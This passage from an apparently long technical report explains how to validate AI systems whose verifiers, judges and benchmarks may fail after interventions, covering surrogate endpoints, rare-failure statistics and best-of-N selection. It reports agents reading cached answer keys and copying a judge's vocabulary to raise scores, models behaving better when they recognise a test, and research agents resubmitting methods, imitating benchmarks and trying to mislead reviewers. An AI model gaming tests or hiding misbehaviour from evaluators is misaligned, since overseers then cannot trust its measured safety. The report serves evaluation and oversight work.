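(pass rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*) = (0.90 − 0.20) / (0.927 − 0.20) = 96%.

In the previous section's terms, the 77.5% figure assumes covariate shift, with the verdict as the input, and the 96% figure assumes label shift. A 90% pass rate is compatible with 55%, 77.5% and 96%, so we can tell which is right only with labels from the new model.

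Disguised failures also occur in real systems. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes commercial agents whose prompts an optimizer kept rewriting to raise a judge's score. On 47 contract-analysis cases, the agents reached a 100% pass rate by reading cached answer keys, but only 68% without them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes another case from the same work, in which a rewritten prompt raised the judge's pass rate for the agents' explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The agents were no more precise at identifying defects. Both papers are one engineer's accounts of his own systems, so they show that the problem occurs but not how often.

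### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem with *surrogate endpoints*, measurements such as blood pressure that they use in place of the outcome patients care about, such as survival. Heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial first identified patients in whom the drugs suppressed the extra beats, then randomly assigned them to continue with a drug or switch to a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, so the drugs more than doubled the death rate despite improving the surrogate.

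In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must satisfy to replace the real outcome. It has to predict the outcome, and once its value is known, the treatment must give no further information about the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

Extra heartbeats did not meet this condition. Untreated patients with few extra beats had a lower risk, but patients whose count was low because of one of these drugs had a high risk. For a verifier, the condition is that an accepted output is as likely to be right after the intervention as before. In the example above, that probability fell from 85% to 60%.

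Even a strong correlation between surrogate and outcome can't establish Prentice's condition, because it comes from untreated cases. Checking the condition requires outcomes from treated cases, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. Evidence from past interventions helps if they resemble the new one. If a judge's scores tracked quality through ten small prompt edits, they will probably track it through an eleventh. But that record is much weaker evidence that they will still track quality after a training run that rewards the model for high scores from the same judge.

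A judge's score is in one respect a worse surrogate than blood pressure, because lowering blood pressure can itself prevent a stroke, while raising a wrong answer's score does not make the answer correct.

### A few labels for each version

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose checking the condition separately for every version of a system. They first use a small set of expensive labels to map each judge score to a level of quality. For each new version, they label another small sample and check whether the quality predicted from the judge's scores matches the labels on average. If it doesn't, the method gives no quality estimate for that version.

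In the disguised-failure example, the predicted quality is 85% for accepted outputs and 10% for rejected ones. The average prediction for the new model is 77.5%, but its true average quality is 55%, a gap of 22.5 percentage points. With 50 labels, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points, so the check would probably detect the problem but would usually miss a gap of 5 points.

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts with five versions, assuming that a label costs 16 times as much as a judge's score. With labels for 5% of the data, the method ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time at a fourteenth of the cost. Its average across all the settings they tried was 94%. The check flagged the one version that was deliberately adversarial. Confidence intervals calculated directly from the judge's scores never contained the true value. Reweighting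 old outputs to estimate the quality of a new version also failed, even when the effective sample size was above 90%. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this failure to limited overlap between old and new outputs.

A developer who uses best-of-N should label accepted outputs, or best-of-N winners, as a separate group, because errors can cancel out in the average accuracy. Suppose the verifier still accepts 60% of outputs after an intervention, but accepted outputs are now right 75% of the time and rejected ones 25%. The average is still 55%, as predicted, but the precision ceiling has fallen by ten points.

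### Selection, training and prompt changes

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares three ways of using a score to change what a system produces: selecting among outputs, training the model's parameters, and rewriting a prompt reused for every request. All three can favor outputs that a judge mistakenly scores highly. Wahi argues that none of the three is always the safest, and illustrates this with a calculation that involves no real language model.

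The calculation has five possible outputs, with probabilities from 50% down to 0.5% and true quality between 0 and 0.9. One judge gives its top score to the rarest output, whose true quality is 0.1. Another gives its top score to the commonest output, whose true quality is 0. Simple formulas stand in for training, which can shift probability freely among the outputs, and for prompt editing, which can shift it only in a fixed pattern and by a limited amount. Working through Wahi's formulas gives these average qualities when each method is at its strongest setting:

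| Method | Judge overrates a rare output | Judge overrates a common output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Best-of-4,096 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Stand-in for training | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Stand-in for prompt editing | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The limit on prompt editing gives some protection when the judge overrates a rare output, but a small change is enough to do nearly all the damage when the judge overrates a common one. The strongest settings are arbitrary, so the table is not a valid basis for ranking the methods. Under the judge that overrates the rare output, best-of-N with fewer candidates reached a quality of 0.68, the highest of any method.

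Limiting how far the outputs move does limit the harm, but only loosely. If the judge's errors all lie within a range of width *M*, Wahi shows that an intervention can change its average overstatement by at most

*M* × √(KL divergence / 2).

This bound is 0.56*M* for best-of-4 and 0.96*M* for best-of-16, and the latter allows almost any amount of error. For a prompt change, the developer usually doesn't know the KL divergence. Limiting the length of the edit is no substitute for knowing it, because one added line can transform a model's behaviour and a long addition may change it very little.

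Prompt changes are easier to inspect than changes from training. A reviewer can read a new prompt and notice copied test cases or phrases the judge tends to score highly, but can't tell from reading it how it will affect every kind of request.

Developers often combine these methods, and an error that is harmless under one can become serious when another follows. Suppose a judge always prefers a certain kind of wrong answer, which the generator produces 0.1% of the time. Best-of-16 then returns that kind of answer on 1.6% of requests. If a new prompt makes the generator produce it 5% of the time, best-of-16 returns it on 56% of requests. A developer who had approved the selector with the old prompt, then approved the new prompt after looking at single outputs, would have seen no sign of the 56% rate.

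### A stronger generator with the same verifier

A verifier can accept a larger share of wrong answers after the generator is replaced, even if nobody has trained the new generator against it. Iyengar measured this on HumanEval with programs from 17 models, using the same two sets of tests as Stroebl and colleagues. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Models with higher single-sample accuracy almost always had higher false-accept rates (Spearman correlation 0.97, and 0.95 on MBPP with ten models). A likely reason is that a weak model's wrong programs often crash or do something unrelated to the task, while a strong model's fail only on unusual inputs that the tests don't cover.

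This is compatible with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues that weaker models have more wrong programs among those accepted. Their finding concerns the share of accepted programs that are wrong, whereas a false-accept rate is the share of wrong programs that are accepted. The table combines Iyengar's two false-accept rates with invented accuracies of 10% and 90%, and assumes that the tests accept every correct program.

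| Per 1,000 programs | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong | 900 | 100 |
| Share of wrong programs accepted | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 13.5 | 31 |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 11.9% | 3.3% |

Accepted programs become more reliable even though the false-accept rate rises about 21-fold, because the odds that an untested program is correct rise 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1.

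An upgrade can have the opposite effect on hard tasks. Suppose the new model raises accuracy on them only from 5% to 10%, while the verifier's false-accept rate rises from 1.5% to 10%. The precision ceiling falls from 78% to 53%. A developer who keeps the old verifier could therefore see better results overall but worse results on hard tasks, where checking matters most.

Reward models behaved differently. Iyengar compared how 19 of them scored wrong answers to MATH-500 from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. When Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each generator's right answers passed, the number fell to nine, about what chance would produce. The reward models had apparently been giving higher scores to all of the larger model's answers, right and wrong alike. A new threshold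 can correct this, but setting it requires labelled right answers from the new generator. Unit tests have no threshold to adjust, so a developer who upgrades the generator may need to write more tests.

Coverage estimates also go out of date. Iyengar used the results of a few early submissions to SWE-bench Verified to predict how many issues a pool of 175 agents would solve between them. Every method's forecast was much too low because the later agents were far stronger.

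### Using a detector on another model

Some detectors read a model's written reasoning or its internal activations, so they depend on the model even more directly than unit tests do. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors of unfaithful reasoning, meaning written reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer, using 14,996 pieces of reasoning from eight models. A detector built for one model and applied to another had an AUC of 0.58 to 0.66 within the same model family, 0.54 to 0.62 across families of open-weight models, and 0.52 to 0.60 from an open-weight model to one available only through a company's interface. The lower ends of these ranges are little better than chance, which is an AUC of 0.5. Training on three or four models raised the AUC on a new one to 0.65.

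Mohammad and colleagues also changed the reasoning in ways that should not affect the detector's verdict, such as paraphrasing it, and counted how often the verdict changed. More than 80% of this instability came from random variation between repeated runs, and the alterations caused the rest. They had preregistered a prediction that the alterations would have a much larger effect. Combining four runs of an ordinary detector removed most of the instability. Before attributing changed verdicts to a new model, a developer should run the detector several times on the old model to see how much the verdicts vary between runs.

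Probes of internal activations face a further obstacle, because two models may use different numbers of activations and arrange them differently. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this by describing each input through its relation to a fixed set of examples, called anchors:

1. Run the same 300 or 600 anchors through both models and record the activations.
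2. For each new input, calculate the angle between its activations and those of every anchor.
3. Train a probe on these angles in the old model.
4. Apply the probe unchanged to the angles in the new model.

Transferring a probe requires no labels for the new model. Averaged over tasks, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original probes' advantage over chance, but the results varied widely. For identifying correct multiple-choice answers, AUC hardly changed on general-knowledge questions from MMLU (96.2% to 95.9%). On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it fell from 89.1% to 72.5%, a loss of over 40% of the probe's advantage. For detecting unsafe replies, the probe that did best in tests on other models scored 86.4% on one dataset, while a probe trained on the new model scored 94.9%.

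Transfer sometimes failed even when a probe trained on the new model would have worked well. A developer can't identify these failures from unlabelled data, so a transferred probe still needs a labelled test, though it may remove the need to train a new one. These failures fit Malik and colleagues' finding that reward models often work poorly when used to train a generator of a different lineage.

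### Models that recognize a test

An intervention can also improve a test result by making the model better at recognizing tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the share of test cases in which a model's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% during one of OpenAI's training runs. They also found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested.

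Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it takes for real use and in none of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 2% of test cases, its measured failure rate is 9.8%. If training raises that share to 20.6%, the measured rate falls to 7.9%. Training would seem to have removed a fifth of the failures, but the model would behave exactly as before in deployment. If it recognized 80% of test cases, the measured rate would be 2%. The model's written reasoning gives only a rough estimate of this bias, since a model may recognize a test without writing that down.

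Excluding cases where the model mentions a test doesn't fully solve the problem, because the remaining cases may be easier or less tempting. Prompts from real conversations, such as those Williams and colleagues replayed, are harder for the model to distinguish from ordinary use.

Tests can also miss a behaviour for simpler reasons, such as having no case that triggers it. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise that the model can't complete without attacking something outside the permitted targets. These tests should help catch the same failure in later models, but they are weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

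### Old and new models on old and new inputs

A difference between this month's results and last month's may come from a new model, different inputs, or both. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* shows how badly a wrong guess about the cause can distort an estimate. Its example is a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. A drop in recorded listening may mean that people are listening less and are therefore more likely to leave, or only that a database fault has lost some of the records.

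The study simulated both causes and tested two ways of estimating the model's performance without new labels. The first, reweighting, assumes that the subscribers changed. The second, optimal transport, pairs each new record with an old one and uses the old record's label, which assumes that only the recording changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1-score, a measure of classifier accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

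| Actual cause | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when the change has the cause it assumes, but does worse than assuming that nothing changed when the other cause, or both, are present. The study's remedy is to identify which parts of the system changed and reproduce those changes on already labeled data.

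A developer who has changed a language model can do something similar more directly, because the old version is usually still available:

1. Keep the old model with its prompt and settings.
2. Collect new inputs after the intervention is final, so that nobody could have tuned the model on them.
3. Run both models on the old inputs and the new ones, with the same selector and the same N.
4. Have raters label the outputs without knowing which model wrote them.

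Here are invented results for the share of accepted outputs that are right:

| | Old inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 85% | 80% |
| New model | 83% | 60% |

The new model scores 2 points lower than the old one on the old inputs, and the old model scores 5 points lower on the new inputs than on the old ones. If these two effects added up, the new model would score 78% on the new inputs. It scores 60%. The other 18 points come from the combination, perhaps because the new model writes convincing wrong answers to a kind of question that is rare in the old inputs. A developer who tested each change separately would miss most of the fall. With 200 labelled outputs in each cell, the standard error of the 18-point figure is about 6 points.

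The design also needs a measure that the intervention did not use. Wahi points out that new inputs and a new evaluator catch different faults. New inputs can expose a model that has memorized test cases, but if the same judge scores them, they won't expose a model that has learned to please the judge. A different evaluator can expose that, but on the old inputs it may miss memorization. Compared with the old model, the new one should therefore produce one of these patterns:

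| Explanation | Score on old inputs | Score on new inputs | Labels on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outputs improved | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| The model memorized test cases | Higher | Same | Same |
| The model learned to please the judge | Higher | Higher | Same |

Because language-model judges share many of their errors, some labels should come from people or from another kind of check, such as running the program. Wahi also recommends including a few test cases with deliberately wrong answer keys. An agent that works through the task has no reason to give the wrong answer, so if it passes, it may have had access to the key. A pass can also be a coincidence, so it is a reason to investigate rather than proof of cheating.

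### How one study checked its interventions

In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner validated, in stages, hundreds of training interventions that AI agents had tuned to raise scores. For each of ten failures, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken opinion, the agents tried to improve a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks. They knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the questions. The overall score was a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by exploiting a single test. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not generalize.

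The researchers used the held-out benchmark, which the agents knew nothing about, to choose among the leading methods, so they needed another measure for the final test. They used Petri, a tool that simulates situations designed to provoke misbehaviour over one or more turns of conversation. Nobody had used Petri's results to select methods at this stage. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on other models, up to 4.7 times as large.

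These checks meet most of the requirements above because they use hidden inputs, a different kind of measure and a comparison with the unchanged model. Petri results sometimes differed from benchmark results. When the researchers told agents to look for more original methods, benchmark scores were as good or better, so on the benchmarks alone the new method would have counted as a success against both power-seeking and sycophancy. On Petri, it was much better against power-seeking but worse against sycophancy.

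The check for side effects was less strict. A method failed if its 95% confidence interval on a test of mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following lay entirely below the original model's. A method that did modest harm could therefore pass if the two intervals overlapped, and the tests did not cover other abilities.

The revised version of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also reports how often the agents cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping to score higher by chance, which deliberately exploits the winner's curse. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts did more than one of these. Among the flagged attempts, only resubmissions reached the top three,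 and none became a reported method. The monitor and the agents both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have missed tricks that the agents also failed to recognize as cheating.

In another experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best of its more than 50 attempts scored 65% on alignment, close to the released model's 72%. Chen and colleagues rejected changes that made the model more aware of evaluations or more likely to refuse harmless requests, but the agent was optimizing Petri's score directly. The 65% is therefore weaker evidence than the earlier Petri results, which came from interventions that had not used Petri. They also did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before applying such a method partway through a model's training.

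## Rare failures, sample sizes and the volume of use

Validation usually covers a few hundred or a few thousand cases, but a popular assistant may handle millions of requests. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 requests has a 90% chance of completing a 1,000-request test without a failure, but it will fail about 100 times in its first million requests. For a failure rate *p* and *n* requests, the expected number of failures is *pn*, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The same formula gives coverage, the probability of at least one right answer in *n* attempts, when *p* is the rate of right answers.

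How much a rare failure matters depends on how much harm it does. A company might tolerate a hundred slightly wrong functions in a million, but not a hundred deleted databases.

### The rule of three

Suppose that n independent trials produce no failures. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

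(1 − *p*)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, so the test is compatible with as many as 10,000 failures in one million uses. The true number could be zero, but a clean record is weak evidence of that. A system with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of passing all 300 trials, yet it would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

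When there are a few failures, the exact version of this calculation is the Clopper–Pearson bound. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses it to limit the error rate of a language-model judge. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n after one failure in n trials and 6.3/n after two. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a developer needs 299 trials with no failures or 473 with one.

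Replaying recent conversations, as Williams and colleagues did for OpenAI, has the same limit. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the method loses resolution as failures become rarer. If 100,000 replayed conversations contained no failure, the rate could still be as high as 30 per million.

For best-of-N, each trial has to be a run of the whole system, because selection can make a rare failure up to N times as common. Three hundred single outputs without a failure are compatible with a 1% failure rate per output, and therefore with a rate as high as 1 − 0.99^16, or 15%, for best-of-16. A 1% bound for best-of-16 requires 300 selected outputs without a failure, each chosen from its own set of 16 candidates.

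### Repeated runs on the same tasks

The rule also requires independent trials, and 30 runs on each of ten tasks are not 300 independent trials. Suppose a system always fails on 5% of the tasks that users bring and never fails on the rest. A random sample of ten tasks has a 60% chance of including none that fail. All 300 runs will then succeed, and so will any further runs on the same tasks. Ten tasks without a failure support an upper bound of only 26% on the share of tasks that fail. With 300 different random tasks, the chance of missing the problem would be about one in five million.

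*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited AI developers' published zero and near-zero results. One result from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's total was the number of challenge tasks, each attempted 30 times, and a Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A reader can't use any of these totals in the rule of three as a count of independent uses. A reported 0% with no number of trials is even less informative, since it could mean none out of ten or three out of a thousand, rounded down. The audit covered one document per developer, so it doesn't show how common such reporting is.

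Milletarì and Kundu provide a framework for separating these sources of uncertainty. Its three levels are scenarios (such as retail or banking, each with its own tools), the tasks within a scenario, and repeated runs of a task. For M tasks with r runs each, the variance of the average success rate is

variance between tasks / M + average variance within a task / (M × r).

Extra runs reduce only the second term. If the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between tasks is 1/12 and the average variance within a task is 1/6. The table gives the standard error for three ways of using 400 runs:

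| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |

Even unlimited runs on the 20 tasks would leave a standard error of 6.5 points. To estimate average performance, a developer should therefore run as many different tasks as possible, once each. The formula applies only if the tasks are a random sample of what users bring, and more runs can't correct a biased choice of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu also point out that the usual standard error is zero when every run of a task succeeds, even though later runs might fail.

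Repeated runs are still needed to tell coverage from consistency (pass^k). Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen-3.8-27b on the 507 business tasks that Li and colleagues used, before and after fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning raised single-attempt success in all five scenarios, by between 4 and 15 percentage points. But the difference in coverage was no longer statistically significant at five attempts and had almost disappeared at twenty. The fine-tuned model had mostly become more consistent at tasks that the original could already do. A developer running best-of-20 with a nearly perfect selector would therefore gain almost nothing from the fine-tuning, although a user who asks once would benefit.

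The averages also combined gains and losses, as the measured success rate rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126. Only 164 of these changes were large enough to be statistically significant on their own, so many may be noise.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

The rule of three uses only whether each output failed. In a test without failures, some queries may have come much closer to causing one than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses how close each query came to forecast risks at a much larger scale than the test.

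A query's *elicitation probability* is the probability that a single output in reply to it shows the behaviour in question. This probability can be small but far from negligible. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, an automatic judge found that 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% got at least one.

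The forecast by Jones and colleagues has six steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each of m evaluation queries.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of queries scores at least that high. Among 1,000 queries, the share is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 1/100 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = *a*ψ + *b*.
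5. For n deployment queries, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + *b*)/*a*.
6. Convert the score back to a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The result is the elicitation probability that one query in n should exceed. It serves as the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

Suppose that one evaluation query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line on this scale means that it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

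| One query in | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

The evaluation would almost certainly contain no failures, even though the riskiest of a million queries is forecast to produce a failure about one time in 15.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many draws follows one of three types of distribution. The upper tail of one type, the Gumbel distribution, produces the straight line. Jones and colleagues give an analogy with scaling laws in model training as a reason to expect this type, but they don't prove that it applies. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that such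 methods rely on a small effective sample of extreme observations. Here that sample is ten queries, regardless of how many the developer tested.

The fitted tail also gives the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the *aggregate risk*, the probability of at least one failure when each query gets one reply:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

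If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the aggregate risk is 63%, although no single query is dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and up to 500,000 for aggregate risk. They tested Claude models of the time and their base versions. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword. Their method fits a line to the top ten scores. For comparison, they also fitted a normal curve to all the scores. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

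| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. If the 72% covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve, which is an advantage because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

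A smaller test came closer to actual use. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted how many contained a key piece of information. The average forecast error for the riskiest query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. In another experiment, they varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and forecast the highest probability that a model would choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points. Answers to such questions may not match what a model does when it can act freely.

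In all these tests, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test new uses, or attackers who change their queries once they learn what works. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the evaluation, which is still far fewer than the billions a large service receives.

### Later tests and other ways to estimate rare failures

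Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast can fail badly on real prompts. They took WildChat prompts labeled toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050 and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

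They identify two causes besides ordinary sampling noise. The tail may curve instead of following a straight line, or the deployment may contain a rare kind of query missing from the evaluation. Suppose one query in 20,000 is of a kind that fails half the time. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none of them, while a million uses would include about 50 and produce about 25 failures. If the scores of common queries carry no information about the rare kind, changing how the line is fitted won't help.

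Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose fine-tuning the model until the forecast is accurate. In their two main test settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. But fine-tuning produces a new model, so its quality needs to be validated again.

Other methods estimate small probabilities without extrapolating from a few extreme queries. Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*, which takes outputs from an altered model that fails more often and corrects for the alteration:

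estimated failure rate = average of [P(output, real model) / P(output, altered model)] × (1 if the output is a failure, 0 if not).

Suppose the altered model fails on a tenth of its outputs, and each failure is a thousand times as likely to come from it as from the real model. Then 500 samples contain about 50 failures, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and the estimated failure rate of the real model is one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need more than half a million outputs to match this precision. In practice the weights vary, so the measured reduction in sample size was smaller, a factor of 10 to 20.

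Angell and colleagues also report that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift a request's failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others. By applying extreme value theory to estimates for many requests, they accurately predicted average and worst-case harm on unseen requests. This supports Jones and colleagues' approach when the test set is representative. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) presents another estimator, which was within a factor of three on 30 of 35 targets. Each of those targets had at least five failures in the reference data, so the results don't show how well the method works on rarer failures.

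*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) observes that failures follow systematic patterns and are not spread evenly over inputs. A developer who knows the pattern can test more heavily where failures concentrate, then reweight the results. How much this reduces the testing needed again depends on whether the developer has correctly identified those kinds of input.

### Choosing N and the selector with a labelled pilot

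Most developers first need to decide how many candidates to draw and how to choose among them. Iyengar proposes making these choices with a *pilot*, a small set of tasks with several labelled candidates each, typically 8 to 64. The method, called SPLIT, estimates how difficulty varies between tasks, how often the verifier accepts right and wrong answers, and how strongly errors are correlated. It then predicts the success rate of every configuration within budget (a generator or mix of generators, N, and the number of judge calls or the acceptance threshold) and selects the one with the highest predicted rate.

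Iyengar tested the method by calibrating it on a random half of each benchmark's tasks, usually with 32 candidates per task, and scoring its choices on the other half. Across mathematics, science questions, programming and software agents, its choices scored 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points below the best configuration in hindsight. Every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points below the best configuration in at least one test. "Use the strongest model" lost about 12 points on MATH because, at small budgets, one sample from that model exceeded the whole budget, while SPLIT drew three samples from a smaller model.

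The range of 0.02 to 0.8 comes from versions of SPLIT that suited each setting. On SWE-bench Verified, a version that assumed the same verifier accuracy for every issue lost 2.4 points. A version that used the pilot to choose between this assumption and a more flexible one lost 0.6 points.

The pilot data also show why a selector needs testing on the intended tasks. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a set of judges and reward models was 86% to 93% accurate, compared with about 81% for selection by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, the same method was about 43% accurate, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call.

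SPLIT's predictions of actual success rates were less consistently accurate. The table compares its average errors, in percentage points, with those of a power law, a simple curve fitted to the pilot results and extended to larger N.

| Quantity forecast | SPLIT | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Selected accuracy, simulated pass/fail verifier | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Selected accuracy, model's verdicts on SWE-bench patches | 2.7 | 6.7 |
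| Selected accuracy, CodeContests public tests | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Coverage, MATH and CodeContests | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Selected accuracy, highest-scoring SWE-bench patch | 3.3 | 1.6 |

SPLIT accounts for the precision ceiling that a pass/fail verifier imposes, but the power law does not. Curve fitting did slightly better than SPLIT for coverage, which has no such ceiling. It also did better for top-score selection, where the prediction depends on the far tail of the scores. When Iyengar replaced the observed tails with normal curves, the prediction at N = 16 went from 5 points too high to 7 points too low. A developer who plans to use the top-score rule with 16 candidates should therefore measure accuracy at N = 16 directly.

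### Why ranking is easier than forecasting

SPLIT could choose well despite these errors because an error that affects all configurations equally doesn't change their order. Suppose three configurations have true success rates of 50%, 55% and 60%, and the predictions are 60%, 65% and 70%. The developer still chooses the best one, but telling customers to expect 70% would overstate its success rate by 10 points.

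The general result takes one step. Let the error of a prediction be the predicted success rate minus the true one. The chosen configuration has the highest prediction, so its prediction is at least as high as that of the truly best configuration. Therefore

loss from the choice ≤ error for the chosen configuration − error for the best configuration.

On MATH with a simulated verifier, the largest prediction error averaged 11.1 points, but the average loss was 0.54 points. Much of the error arose because one half of the tasks was harder than the other, which raised or lowered all the configurations' scores together. Iyengar also derives a formal guarantee, but for a typical test of this size it only limits the loss to about 60 points, so the evidence for small losses comes from the experiments.

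Rough forecasts can still rank options whose risks differ widely. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose which of two models should write queries for finding failures. The choice was right 63% of the time overall, and 79% when the options' true risks differed by a factor of more than 100.

A pilot can be large enough to choose a configuration but too small to support a claim about its success rate. The chosen configuration's predicted rate is also too high on average, because choosing the best performer favors lucky results (the winner's curse), so estimating that rate requires testing on new tasks.

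### A validation plan for a best-of-16 coding assistant

Suppose a company wants an assistant to fix bugs. For each bug report, the assistant generates 16 patches, runs the existing tests on them, and submits the passing patch that a judge scores highest. If none passes, it submits nothing.

Before testing, the company writes down two claims about bug reports like those from the past three months. The first is that at least 80% of requests get a correct patch. The second is that fewer than 1% get a patch that would cause serious damage, such as deleting data or exposing passwords. A request that gets no patch counts as a failure under the first claim but not under the second.

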